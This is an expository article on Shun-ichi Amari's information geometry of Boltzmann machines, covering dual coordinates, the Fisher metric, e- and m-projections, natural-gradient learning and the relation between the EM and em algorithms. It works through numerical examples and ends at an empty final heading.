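# Shun-ichi Amari's information geometry of Boltzmann machines and the EM algorithm

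## What does it mean to treat a family of neural networks as a geometric space?

Information geometry is the study of families of probability distributions as geometric spaces. Each distribution in a family is a point, and the family's parameters serve as coordinates, much as latitude and longitude do on a globe. A smooth space of this kind is called a statistical manifold. Choosing the model that best fits some data then means finding the nearest point on a surface.

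Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematical engineer born in 1936, established and named the field of information geometry. He received the 2025 Kyoto Prize in Advanced Technology, and the Kyoto Prize's *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025) credits him with theoretical work on machine learning going back to 1967. *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (Nielsen, 2018) traces the geometry further back, to the statistician Harold Hotelling, who treated a family of distributions as a curved space in the late 1920s, and to C. R. Rao, who did the same independently in 1945. Amari investigated the dual character of such spaces, which have two natural kinds of straight line.

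Amari, Kurata and Nagaoka (1992), in *Information geometry of Boltzmann machines*, applied this geometry to neural networks. They treated all networks of one type with the same pattern of connections as a single manifold, with the connection weights as coordinates, so that a network traces a curve as it learns. They studied the whole family because the behaviour of a single network does not show what a given pattern of connections can and cannot do. Amari (1995), in *The EM Algorithm and Information Geometry in Neural Network Learning*, considered networks with some units unobserved in the data. He compared the statisticians' EM algorithm with a geometric one, written em in lower case, and found that they agree under a certain condition but not in general.

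### The Boltzmann machine

A Boltzmann machine, in the definition of Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, is a network of symmetrically connected, neuron-like units that make random decisions about whether to be on or off. Write xᵢ = 1 when unit i is on and xᵢ = 0 when it is off. Each unit has a bias hᵢ, and each connected pair has a weight wᵢⱼ, the same in both directions. The units update one at a time. Unit i adds its bias to the weights from whichever neighbours are on, and switches on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that sum. After many updates the network settles into an equilibrium in which each pattern x of ons and offs turns up with a fixed probability:

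p(x) = exp(Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − ψ)

The second sum runs over pairs of units, and ψ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A positive weight makes two units more likely to be on together, and a negative weight makes this less likely.

Some units are visible, and the data supply their values. Others are hidden units, which correspond to nothing in the data but let the network produce dependencies among the visible units that direct connections alone could not.

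A network of n binary units has 2ⁿ possible patterns. The distributions that give every pattern a positive probability form a space of 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions, as Nakahara and Amari (2002) explain in *Information-Geometric Measure for Neural Spikes*. A Boltzmann machine has only n biases and at most n(n − 1)/2 weights, so a machine with ten units has up to 55 parameters, while the full space has 1,023 dimensions. The distributions that Boltzmann machines can represent therefore form a lower-dimensional surface within the full space, and most distributions lie off it.

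### Divergence in place of distance

To speak of the nearest machine one needs a measure of separation. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

the average under q of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. When q is the distribution of patterns in a data set, the p that minimises KL(q‖p) is also the p that makes the data most probable, so minimising the divergence is the same thing as maximum-likelihood fitting.

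KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, if two units agree 80 per cent of the time, with q(00) = q(11) = 0.4 and q(01) = q(10) = 0.1, the divergence from q to the uniform distribution, which gives each pattern 0.25, is 0.193. In the other direction it is 0.223. Amari (2010), in *Information geometry in optimization, machine learning and statistical inference*, points out that a divergence behaves like the square of a distance.

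### Two coordinate systems

The Boltzmann machine belongs to a class of models that statisticians call exponential families, whose members all have the form

p(x) = exp(Σ θᵢtᵢ(x) − ψ(θ)),

where the tᵢ are fixed functions of the data. For a Boltzmann machine the tᵢ are the single units xᵢ and the products xᵢxⱼ of connected pairs, and the θᵢ are the biases and weights. These θ, the natural parameters, form the first coordinate system. (With hidden units the statement still holds for the joint distribution of all the units. It generally fails for the visible units alone, which is why hidden units make learning harder.)

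The normalising term ψ turns out to carry most of the structure. It is a convex function of θ, and physicists know it as the free energy. Its slope in the direction θᵢ is the average value of tᵢ:

ηᵢ = ∂ψ/∂θᵢ = E[tᵢ(x)]

For a Boltzmann machine, the η are averages an observer could measure by watching the network run. They give how often each unit is on and how often each connected pair is on together. Because ψ is strictly convex, no two settings of the network's parameters θ give the same slopes η, so η identifies a distribution just as well as θ does and forms a second coordinate system. In turn, θ is the slope of a dual convex function of η, which for these families is the negative of the entropy.

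With two units, the conversion is short enough to do by hand. Nakahara and Amari give θ₁ = log(p(10)/p(00)), θ₂ = log(p(01)/p(00)), and θ₁₂ = log(p(11)p(00)/(p(01)p(10))). Here are three distributions in both systems. The first describes the pair of units above.

| Distribution | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10, 11 | θ₁, θ₂, θ₁₂ | η₁, η₂, η₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, correlated units | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | −1.386, −1.386, 2.773 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |
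| p*, uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| p, independent units, each on with probability 0.6 | 0.16, 0.24, 0.24, 0.36 | 0.405, 0.405, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.36 |

A two-unit Boltzmann machine with biases of −1.386 and a weight of 2.773 therefore reproduces q exactly. The last θ coordinate is zero whenever the units are independent.

### The Fisher metric

Between two distributions that are very close together, the asymmetry of the KL divergence disappears to leading order, and what remains is quadratic in the small change dθ:

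KL(p(θ)‖p(θ + dθ)) ≈ ½ Σ gᵢⱼ dθᵢ dθⱼ

The numbers gᵢⱼ form the Fisher information matrix, defined in general as gᵢⱼ = E[(∂ log p/∂θᵢ)(∂ log p/∂θⱼ)]. In an exponential family, they are the second derivatives of ψ, or equivalently the covariances of the tᵢ. The matrix is called the Fisher metric when it is used to measure distance locally.

Moving a single unit's probability of being on from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a divergence of about 0.0002, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 gives about 0.0039, some twenty times as much. The second divergence should be larger, since that move halves the rate of a rare event, the unit being off, and is much easier to detect in data. Nielsen reports a theorem of the Russian mathematician Nikolai Chentsov that gives a reason for choosing the Fisher metric. Up to a constant factor, it is the only metric that stays the same when one splits outcomes into finer outcomes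 in fixed proportions.

The metric also defines right angles. Two directions of change are orthogonal if the changes they produce in the log-probability are uncorrelated. For two units, changing the correlation parameter θ₁₂ with the firing rates η₁ and η₂ fixed is orthogonal to changing the rates with θ₁₂ fixed. Nakahara and Amari use this to separate the interaction between two neurons from their individual firing rates. The more familiar correlation coefficient does not separate them in this way.

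### Two kinds of straight line

There are two obvious ways to go halfway from one distribution to another. One is to average the probabilities; the other is to average the log-probabilities and then rescale so that the total is one. Hino, Akaho and Murata (2022), in *Geometry of EM and Related Iterative Algorithms*, write the two paths, for t between 0 and 1, as

- the m-geodesic (m for mixture): r = (1 − t)p + tq
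- the e-geodesic (e for exponential): log r = (1 − t) log p + t log q + a(t), where a(t) does the rescaling.

Pooling equal amounts of data from two Boltzmann machines gives the midpoint of the m-geodesic between them, while averaging their weights and biases gives the midpoint of the e-geodesic.

Averaging the parameters of two machines can give a very different result from pooling their data. Suppose that both units of one machine are on with probability 0.9, independently, and both units of another with probability 0.1. The biases are 2.197 in the first machine and −2.197 in the second, and the weight is zero in both, so averaging the parameters sets everything to zero, which gives the uniform distribution. Pooling the data gives probabilities of 0.41 each for the states 00 and 11 and 0.09 each for 01 and 10. The units are strongly correlated in the pooled data, although they were independent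 in each machine.

An exponential family therefore has two kinds of straight line: e-geodesics, which are straight in the coordinates θ, and m-geodesics, which are straight in the coordinates η. The map from θ to η is the gradient of ψ, which is not linear, so a path that is straight in one system generally bends in the other. Straightness here depends on how distributions combine, not on length. Amari notes in his 2010 introduction that neither kind of geodesic is the shortest path under the Fisher metric.

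A set of distributions is e-flat if it contains the whole e-geodesic between any two of its members, and m-flat if it contains the whole m-geodesic. Boltzmann machines with a fixed pattern of connections are e-flat, because averaging the weights of two of them gives another with the same connections. They are not m-flat in general, as in the example above of pooled data from machines with no connections. Sets that fix some averages and leave the rest free are m-flat. An example is the set of all distributions in which unit 1 is on half the time.

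### Projections and the Pythagorean theorem

Because the KL divergence has a direction, "nearest point" has two meanings. Given a distribution q, its m-projection onto a set of models is the p in the set that minimises KL(q‖p). Given a model p, its e-projection onto a set of distributions is the q in that set that minimises KL(q‖p). The names come from the geodesic that meets the set at a right angle. Hino and colleagues derive this by setting the derivative of the divergence to zero. For the m-projection onto an exponential family, the condition works out to

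E_q[tᵢ] = E_p[tᵢ] for every i.

The best-fitting Boltzmann machine without hidden units is the one that matches the data in how often each unit is on and how often each connected pair is on together. The Boltzmann learning rule approaches that match step by step.

In school geometry, the squares on the two shorter sides of a right triangle add up to the square on the longest. The KL divergence obeys a version of the same law. For any three distributions in an exponential family, cancelling terms in the definition gives

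KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p*) − KL(p*‖p) = Σ (ηᵢ(q) − ηᵢ(p*))(θᵢ(p*) − θᵢ(p)).

The right-hand side corresponds to the cosine term in the law of cosines. It is zero exactly when the m-geodesic from q to p* meets the e-geodesic from p* to p at a right angle. In that case KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p*) + KL(p*‖p), which is the generalised Pythagorean theorem.

The m-projection of q onto an e-flat set is unique. Let p* be such a projection, and let p be any other point in the set. Because the set is e-flat, it contains the e-geodesic from p* to p. The m-geodesic from q to p* is perpendicular to the set at p*, so it is also perpendicular to this e-geodesic. By the theorem, KL(q‖p) exceeds KL(q‖p*) by KL(p*‖p), which is positive, so no other point can be an m-projection of q. If the set is not e-flat, the e-geodesic may leave it, and the argument fails. Exchanging the e- and m-geodesics in the proof shows that an e-projection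 onto an m-flat set is also unique. Montúfar (2016), in *Geometry of Boltzmann Machines*, credits the 1992 paper with describing the Boltzmann machine as an e-flat manifold on which the maximum-likelihood fit is the unique m-projection.

### Two units, worked through

Suppose we remove the connection between the two units and look for the best remaining model of q. The candidates are the independent distributions, those with θ₁₂ = 0, which form a two-dimensional e-flat surface in a three-dimensional space. The m-projection keeps the firing rates of q, both 0.5, and sets θ₁₂ to zero. This gives the uniform distribution p*, at a divergence of 0.193. Nakahara and Amari identify this minimum divergence with the mutual information between the units, the standard measure of how much information each unit provides about the other.

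In the model p in the table, each unit is on with probability 0.6. Only η₁₂ changes between q and p*, by 0.15, and only θ₁ and θ₂ change between p* and p. Every product in the cosine term therefore contains a zero, so the divergences must add. Direct calculation gives KL(q‖p) = 0.234, which is the sum of KL(q‖p*) = 0.193 and KL(p*‖p) = 0.041. The 0.193 comes from ignoring the correlation, and every independent model's divergence from q includes it. The 0.041 comes from having the rates wrong, and better biases would remove it.

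Projection onto the same surface in the other direction may not be unique. For example, if the correlation is stronger, with q(00) = q(11) = 0.45 and q(01) = q(10) = 0.05, two independent distributions r minimise KL(r‖q). Each unit is on with probability 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. Both have a divergence of 0.498, while the uniform distribution between them is slightly worse, at 0.511. The m-projection of q is still unique, and it is still the uniform distribution.

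## How did the 1992 paper describe learning in a Boltzmann machine?

The Boltzmann machine had a learning rule seven years before Amari and colleagues described its geometry. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, adjusted each weight by comparing two frequencies:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is how often units i and j are on together when the visible units are fixed to the data, p′ᵢⱼ is how often they are on together when the network runs freely, and ε is the step size. If a pair is on together more often with the data than in the free-running network, its weight increases. A bias acts like a weight from an extra unit that is always on, so biases follow the same rule, using how often a single unit is on instead of a pair. Ackley and colleagues found it surprising that the rule is local, meaning that the change in a weight depends only on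 the two units it joins, even though the best value for that weight depends on all the other weights.

The rule is gradient descent on the KL divergence. Take a network with no hidden units, and let q be the distribution of the data. Only the term −E_q[log p] in KL(q‖p) depends on the network's parameters, and for an exponential family it equals ψ(θ) − Σ θᵢηᵢ(q). The slope of ψ in the direction θᵢ is ηᵢ(p), so

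∂KL(q‖p)/∂θᵢ = ηᵢ(p) − ηᵢ(q).

A gradient descent step changes each parameter in proportion to ηᵢ(q) − ηᵢ(p), which for a weight is pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ. The second derivatives of the divergence are those of ψ, which make up the Fisher matrix. That matrix is positive definite, so the divergence is convex with a single minimum.

### One flat surface, one answer

When every pair of the n units is connected, the manifold has n(n + 1)/2 dimensions, one for each bias and weight. For ten units, that is 55 of the full space's 1,023 dimensions. The other 968 are interactions among three or more units, which are all zero in this machine. Deleting a connection fixes one more coordinate at zero, so the manifold loses a dimension but stays e-flat. Montúfar (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives the dimension for any pattern of connections as the number of units plus the number of connections.

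Since the surface is e-flat, learning without hidden units is an m-projection and has one solution, the machine whose on-rates and pairwise frequencies match those of the data. The dissertation *Spectral Inference Methods on Sparse Graphs* (2016) describes the same solution as the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those with these averages. It therefore adds no structure beyond what the averages require.

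Sometimes that leaves out everything of interest. Ackley and colleagues give the example of three units, an even number of which must always be on. If the patterns 000, 011, 101 and 110 each occur a quarter of the time, every unit is on half the time and every pair is on together a quarter of the time, just as with three fair coins. The m-projection is therefore the uniform distribution, at a divergence of log 2, or 0.693. A fully visible machine that starts with all its parameters at zero is already at its best fit, so the learning rule does not change them.

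The solution may also require infinitely large weights to rule out patterns that never occur in the data. Ackley and colleagues avoided this by adding noise to their training patterns. In one experiment, they switched each "on" unit off with probability 0.15 and each "off" unit on with probability 0.05.

### The metric and the two connections

Amari and colleagues put two kinds of structure on this manifold: an invariant metric and a dual pair of affine connections. The metric is the Fisher metric. Its entry for two weights wᵢⱼ and wₖₗ is the covariance of the two pairs' activity,

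E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxⱼ]E[xₖxₗ],

so it measures how far changing one weight disturbs the statistic that belongs to the other. "Invariant" means that the length of a small change does not depend on the parameters in which one writes it.

An affine connection, which is unrelated to the connections between the network's units, is a rule for carrying a direction from one point of a curved space to another, and it determines which paths count as straight. The e-connection keeps the direction's θ components fixed, and its straight paths are the e-geodesics. The m-connection keeps the η components fixed, and its straight paths are the m-geodesics. The two connections are dual, meaning that when the e-connection carries one direction along a path and the m-connection carries another along the same path, the inner product of the two directions under the Fisher metric stays the same. This is because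 the inner product is Σ dθᵢ dηᵢ, with dθ taken from the first direction and dη from the second, and both sets of components stay fixed. Directions that start at right angles therefore stay at right angles, which neither connection guarantees by itself.

### The corrected rule

From this geometry Amari and colleagues drew what they called a natural modification of the learning rule. Montúfar gives it in his 2016 talk as

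Δθ = εG⁻¹(η(q) − η(p)),

where G is the Fisher matrix. The bracket is the 1985 rule, and the new part is the factor G⁻¹. A small change dθ in the parameters changes the averages by G dθ, so the factor cancels and the averages move by ε(η(q) − η(p)), straight towards their targets. The network follows an m-geodesic of its own manifold.

Fujiwara and Amari (1995), in *Gradient systems in view of information geometry*, solved the motion exactly for infinitely small steps. Each average obeys

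ηᵢ(t) = ηᵢ(q) + (ηᵢ(0) − ηᵢ(q))e⁻ᵗ,

so every gap shrinks by the same factor in the same time, wherever the network starts. They also proved that this holds when q lies off the manifold. The network then heads for the m-projection of q, and every distribution on the way is one that the machine can produce.

The corrected rule is the natural gradient method for one family of models, which Amari later described in general form in 1998. For a Boltzmann machine without hidden units, the rule is also the same as Newton's method, because the Fisher matrix is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. In most other models the two matrices differ.

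### Two units, with the connection restored

With its connection restored, the two-unit machine can match the earlier data exactly, with a weight of w = 2.77 and biases of h = −1.39. If learning starts with the weight and biases at zero, the network produces the uniform distribution. Each unit is on half the time, as in the data, so the gradient for the biases is zero. The units are on together 25% of the time, compared with 40% in the data, so the gradient for the weight is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

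The Fisher matrix at this point, with rows and columns in the order h₁, h₂, w, is

| | h₁ | h₂ | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| w | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |

The step that this matrix turns into (0, 0, 0.15) is 2.4 for the weight and −1.2 for each bias. The biases go down because raising the weight alone would make both units come on too often.

| | w | h | Both units on | KL(q‖p) |
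|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.193 |
| One ordinary step, ε = 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.279 | 0.172 |
| One natural-gradient step, ε = 1 | 2.40 | −1.20 | 0.384 | 0.003 |
| Two natural-gradient steps | 2.75 | −1.38 | 0.399 | 0.00001 |
| Exact solution | 2.77 | −1.39 | 0.400 | 0 |

The natural-gradient step falls a little short because it uses the metric at the starting point for the whole step, even though the metric changes as the network's parameters change.

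A larger ε would speed up the ordinary rule, but any ε above about 3.3 makes the parameters oscillate with growing swings. Near the solution, the divergence curves about 24 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest, in which the weight rises while the biases fall. Even at ε = 3, the error along the shallow direction shrinks by only 8 per cent a step. Ackley and colleagues had described the same difficulty as a ravine, where a step large enough to make progress along the floor sends the weights back and forth up the sides. They used only the sign of pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ and moved every weight by a fixed amount. The Fisher matrix instead rescales the steep and shallow directions until they match.

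The ordinary gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. If the units take the values −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the family of distributions is the same, but one ordinary gradient step of size 1 from zero, converted back to the old parameters, now gives w = 2.4 and h = −1.2. In the −1/+1 notation, the Fisher matrix at zero is the identity, so the ordinary and natural gradients agree there. The natural gradient points the same way in both notations.

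### What hidden units change

Adding one hidden unit lets the machine follow the even-number rule, which it could not do with only visible units. In one such machine, the three visible units each have a bias of −5 and are connected to each other with weights of −10. Each is also connected with a weight of 20 to the hidden unit, which has a bias of −20. The hidden unit then tends to turn on when two or more visible units are on, and an even number of visible units are on 98.8 per cent of the time.

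The joint distributions of all four units still form an e-flat manifold. The distributions of the visible units alone generally do not, because each visible probability is a sum over hidden states, and the logarithm of a sum is not linear in the parameters. A smaller network shows the failure. Take three visible units connected only to one hidden unit. Once the hidden unit's state is known the visible units are independent, so each correlation between two of them comes from the hidden unit pushing both the same way or pushing them opposite ways. The product of the three pairwise covariances can therefore never be negative. Now consider two such machines:

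- In machine A, units 1 and 2 agree 90 per cent of the time and unit 3 is independent of both.
- In machine B, the patterns 101 and 010 have probability 0.375 each and the other six patterns share the remaining 0.25 equally.

Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling gives the halfway point, which assigns probability 0.05 to each of 100 and 011 and 0.15 to each of the other six patterns. Unit 1 agrees with unit 2 60 per cent of the time, and with unit 3 equally often, but units 2 and 3 agree only 40 per cent of the time. Two covariances are therefore positive and one is negative, which no network of this kind can produce. The set is therefore not e-flat, so the proof that the best fit is unique no longer applies.

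The set may not be a smooth surface. Montúfar notes that it can cross itself and can have fewer dimensions than the network has parameters. For example, if all the weights of a hidden unit are zero, its bias has no effect on the visible units. The Fisher matrix of the visible distribution then has no inverse, so a corrected rule that needs the inverse can't be applied.

With hidden units, the learning rule keeps its form, but pᵢⱼ is now averaged over the hidden states, using the network's conditional distribution given each data pattern. The second derivatives of the divergence become the covariance of the tᵢ in the free-running network minus their average covariance when the visible units are fixed. If the subtracted matrix is larger in some direction, the divergence curves downwards in that direction, so it is no longer convex and can have local minima.

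Ackley and colleagues encountered these minima in experiments. They trained networks to pass a signal between two groups of visible units through a few hidden units, which had to learn a code for each signal. With four signals and two hidden units, all 250 runs reached a best solution, after a median of 110 rounds of learning. With eight signals and three hidden units, 16 of 20 runs produced eight different codes within 4,000 rounds, and the other four produced only seven. The seven-code solutions were local minima, almost as good as the best solutions and far more numerous.

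### From one projection to two manifolds

Returning to the joint distributions of visible and hidden units recovers the flat geometry. Because the hidden units are not observed, the data are consistent with many joint distributions. These form the data manifold, which contains every joint distribution q whose visible part is the observed distribution Q. Fujiwara and Amari credit the 1992 paper with proving that learning amounts to minimizing KL(q‖p) over q on this manifold and p on the model manifold.

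The equivalence follows from splitting the joint divergence into two parts, where v stands for a visible pattern and h for a hidden one:

KL(q‖p) = KL(Q‖p_visible) + Σ Q(v) KL(q(h|v)‖p(h|v))

For any machine p, the best q has the same probabilities as p for the hidden units given the visible ones. This makes the last term zero, leaving only the divergence that the 1985 rule reduces.

With ten visible units and two hidden ones, the formulas of Fujiwara and Amari give the model manifold 78 dimensions and the data manifold 3,072, inside a 4,095-dimensional space. Without hidden units, the data manifold shrinks to a point, and the problem is again a single m-projection. The model manifold is e-flat and the data manifold is m-flat, so projecting a given point on either manifold onto the other gives a unique result. But the closest pair of points need not be unique. In a fully connected network,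 swapping the roles of two hidden units gives a different joint distribution with the same fit. Projecting back and forth between the manifolds is one way to look for a closest pair. Fujiwara and Amari proposed moving both points at once, each by its own metric-corrected flow, and expected this to converge much faster.

### The cost of the averages and the metric

All these rules need averages from the free-running network, and an exact average is a sum over every pattern, which means 1,024 terms for ten units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Osogami (2017), in *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models*, notes that the gradient and second derivatives have elegant formulas but are generally intractable to compute. Ackley and colleagues estimated the averages by letting the network settle and then counting. Even their ten-unit network for four signals settled 16 times for each change of the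 weights, and they called the algorithm very slow.

The Fisher matrix adds computation. For a hundred fully connected units, it has 5,050 rows and about 12.8 million distinct entries, which involve averages over as many as four units at a time. Using its inverse also makes learning nonlocal, unlike the 1985 rule. In the two-unit example, each bias changed by −1.2 even though its unit was already on exactly as often as in the data. In a larger network, the change in each weight can depend on the statistics of every pair of units.

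## How does the em algorithm learn with hidden units, and when is it the same as EM?

In 1977, before the Boltzmann machine existed, the statisticians Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general way of fitting models with unobserved variables. Fitting such a model would be an ordinary maximum-likelihood problem if the hidden values were known. The algorithm therefore alternates between using the current model to work out how probable each hidden value is and using those probabilities to refit the model.

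Let v stand for the observed variables, h for the hidden ones, Q for the observed distribution and θₜ for the parameters after t rounds. Each round of EM has two steps:

- **E-step.** Compute p(h|v; θₜ), the current model's probabilities for the hidden values given each observation, and use them to average the log-probability of the complete data: L(θ) = Σ Q(v) p(h|v; θₜ) log p(v, h; θ), with the sum running over v and h.
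- **M-step.** Choose as θₜ₊₁ the θ that maximises L(θ).

The em algorithm starts instead from the two manifolds. It also alternates, between a model pₜ on the model manifold and a distribution qₜ on the data manifold:

- **e-step.** Project pₜ onto the data manifold, taking as qₜ₊₁ the q that minimises KL(q‖pₜ).
- **m-step.** Project qₜ₊₁ onto the model manifold, taking as pₜ₊₁ the p that minimises KL(qₜ₊₁‖p).

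### Why the fit never gets worse

EM and em are the same algorithm when the data manifold contains every joint distribution whose visible part is Q, as it did for the Boltzmann machine. The divergence then splits, as before, into a visible part, KL(Q‖p_visible), and a conditional part. The e-step holds p fixed, so it cannot change the visible part, but it brings the conditional part to zero by taking qₜ₊₁(v, h) = Q(v)pₜ(h|v). The E-step computes the same probabilities for the hidden values, pₜ(h|v). In the m-step, KL(qₜ₊₁‖p) equals a constant minus L(θ), so minimising the divergence maximises L, as the M-step does.

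Each step minimises the divergence over one of its two arguments, so

KL(qₜ₊₁‖pₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(qₜ₊₁‖pₜ) ≤ KL(qₜ‖pₜ).

The middle quantity equals KL(Q‖pₜ) on the visible units alone, because the conditional part is zero just after an e-step. The fit to the observed data therefore never gets worse either. If the model manifold is e-flat, the Pythagorean theorem also gives the size of each round's improvement. It is KL(pₜ₊₁‖pₜ), from refitting the model, plus the average divergence between the old and new conditional distributions of the hidden variables, which the next e-step removes.

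### Two normal curves and four data points

An equal mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1, can model the observations −2, −1, 1 and 2. The hidden variable is which component produced each observation. Only the means are unknown, and they start at −1 and 1.

For means of ±μ, the probability that the second component produced x is 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵘˣ), with u standing for μ in the exponent. At μ = 1 this gives 0.018, 0.119, 0.881 and 0.982 for the four observations. The e-step attaches these probabilities to the data. The m-step then moves the second mean to the average of the observations weighted by them:

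(−2 × 0.018 − 1 × 0.119 + 1 × 0.881 + 2 × 0.982) / 2 = 1.345

The denominator is 2 because the four probabilities add up to 2. By symmetry the first mean moves to −1.345.

| | Means | Average log-probability of an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ±1 | −1.7895 |
| After one round | ±1.345 | −1.7140 |
| After two rounds | ±1.427 | −1.7101 |
| Limit | ±1.441 | −1.7100 |

The table gives log-probabilities because the KL divergence from four isolated points to a smooth curve is infinite. The infinite part does not depend on the means, so we can drop it. The first round raises the average log-probability by 0.0756, of which 0.0595 comes from refitting the means and 0.0161 from the change in the hidden-value probabilities.

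Near the limit, each round cuts the remaining error to about an eighth. Convergence is slower when the components overlap more, because the hidden values are less certain and the probabilities in the e-step depend more heavily on the current guess. For example, if the observations are −1.5, −0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, the means converge to ±0.855, and each round only halves the error.

### The same steps in a Boltzmann machine

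In a Boltzmann machine, the e-step fixes the visible units to each data pattern and finds the distribution of the hidden units. The m-step then finds the weights and biases that reproduce the resulting averages. This is the same problem as training a machine without hidden units, and it usually has no closed-form solution, so each round of em includes a full run of another iterative method. Gunawardana and Byrne (2005), in *Convergence Theorems for Generalized Alternating Minimization Procedures*, mention gradient descent and iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts the model to match one average at a time.

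Stopping the inner run after a single gradient step gives the 1985 learning rule. That rule and the m-step leave the weights unchanged at the same points, where the free-running averages match those with the visible units fixed. *Boltzmann Machines and the EM algorithm* likewise finds that EM yields the same solutions as the 1985 rule. It also reports that EM is significantly faster than gradient methods for a special class of machines that includes feedforward networks and clustering models.

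### When the data manifold fixes only averages

Amari also considered a less detailed description of the data. In an exponential family, some of the statistics tᵢ involve only visible variables and others involve hidden ones. The data determine only the averages of the visible statistics, so one can define the data manifold as all members of the family whose visible statistics have the observed averages. This set is still m-flat, but it is larger than the set of distributions in the family whose visible part is exactly Q. Hino and colleagues credit Amari with showing that the E-step and the e-step can give different estimates in this setting.

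The difference comes from the visible part of q. Minimising KL(q‖p) with only those averages fixed gives

q(v, h) ∝ p(v, h) exp(Σ λᵢtᵢ(v)),

where the sum covers the visible statistics and the λᵢ take whatever values make their averages correct. The extra factor does not involve h, so q still has the model's conditional distribution p(h|v). But its visible part is now a reweighted version of the model's own distribution, which need not resemble Q. The E-step averages p(h|v) over the actual observations, while the e-step averages it over this reweighted distribution.

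In the normal mixture, the only visible statistic is x, because the variances are fixed. The average of x is 0 both in the data and in the starting model, which has means of ±1, so the model already lies on the larger data manifold. The e-step and m-step both leave the model unchanged, so the means stay at ±1, while EM moves them to ±1.345. If the description of the data also includes the average of x², which is 2.5, the means move to ±1.158 in the first round, still short of the EM result.

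Hino and colleagues say the discrepancy arises because averaging and conditioning do not commute. The relevant hidden statistic here is x multiplied by an indicator of the second component. Its expected value given an observation x is x·p(second component | x), which averages 0.672 over the four observations. Dividing by 0.5, the average probability of the second component, gives the EM mean of 1.345. Averaging the observations first gives x = 0, where the same expression is 0. With a single observation at 0, EM would move both means to 0 in one round, while em with only the average fixed would again leave them at ±1.

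The two steps do agree if the expected value of each hidden statistic, given the visible variables, is a linear function of the visible statistics, possibly plus a constant. The average of such a function depends only on the averages of its inputs, which are the same in the data and in q. Here the expected value is x/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), which is not linear in x.

A model in which v and h are jointly normal meets the condition if the data manifold fixes the averages of v and v², because the expected values of h, vh and h² given v are at most quadratic in v and therefore linear in v and v². A model with binary units meets it if the visible statistics include an indicator for every visible pattern, because any function of the visible pattern is a linear combination of these indicators. Fixing their averages fixes the whole of Q, which brings back the case in which EM and em coincide.

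If the data manifold for a Boltzmann machine fixed only the visible units' on-rates and pairwise frequencies, it would lose information that hidden units can use. For example, the even-number rule would give the same data manifold as three fair coins, so em could not learn the rule.

### The models Amari treated

Amari compares the two algorithms at length in a second paper, *Information geometry of the EM and em algorithms for neural networks* (1995). He proves a condition that guarantees they are equivalent and describes them as equivalent in most cases. In his shorter note, however, he calls them different in general. The two descriptions are consistent if most applications keep the full set of observations, as the first version of the normal-mixture example did.

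The longer paper treats three models, all of which fit in the same framework but differ in what is hidden:

- In a **stochastic multilayer perceptron**, the hidden units between input and output switch on at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Their states are the hidden variables.
- In a **mixture of experts**, a gating network chooses among several smaller networks according to the input. The hidden variable is the choice.
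- In a **normal mixture**, the hidden variable is the component that produced the observation.

The amount of computation in an exact E-step depends heavily on the model. A mixture with ten components needs ten probabilities for each observation, while a perceptron with ten hidden units has 1,024 possible hidden patterns, and that number doubles with each added unit. *Using the EM algorithm to train neural networks* (2004) identifies situations where EM may be of limited value for multilayer perceptrons.

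### Who contributed what

The interpretation of EM as alternating projection predates 1995. In 1984, Imre Csiszár and Gábor Tusnády derived EM as the alternating minimisation of a KL divergence between two sets of distributions. Amari's e-projection is what Csiszár had earlier called an I-projection. Csiszár's *On Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background* (2008) places EM in a wider class of iterated projections that also includes iterative scaling, a method for fitting exponential families.

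The application to Boltzmann machines with hidden units also had more than one source. Byrne used alternating minimisation to train them and described its close relationship to gradient learning and EM in *Alternating minimization and Boltzmann machine learning* (1992). The paper appeared in the same journal volume as the 1992 paper by Amari, Kurata and Nagaoka.

Radford Neal and Geoffrey Hinton reached a similar picture without the geometry, in work drafted in 1993 and published in 1998. They defined a single function of the model and of a distribution over the hidden variables:

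F = E_q[log p(v, h)] + the average entropy of q(h|v)

F resembles the negative of what physicists call free energy. The E-step maximises F over the distribution of the hidden variables, and the M-step maximises it over the model's parameters. Raising F is the same as lowering the divergence, because KL(q‖p) equals −F minus the entropy of Q, and that entropy is fixed. Neal and Hinton used this view of EM to justify an incremental version that recalculates the hidden-value probabilities for only part of the data before each M-step.

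Csiszár and Tusnády had introduced the alternation between the two steps before Amari. Amari's contribution was to put the steps into the dual geometry, where flatness explains why each projection is unique, and to distinguish the geometric algorithm (em) from the statistical one (EM).

### What the algorithm converges to

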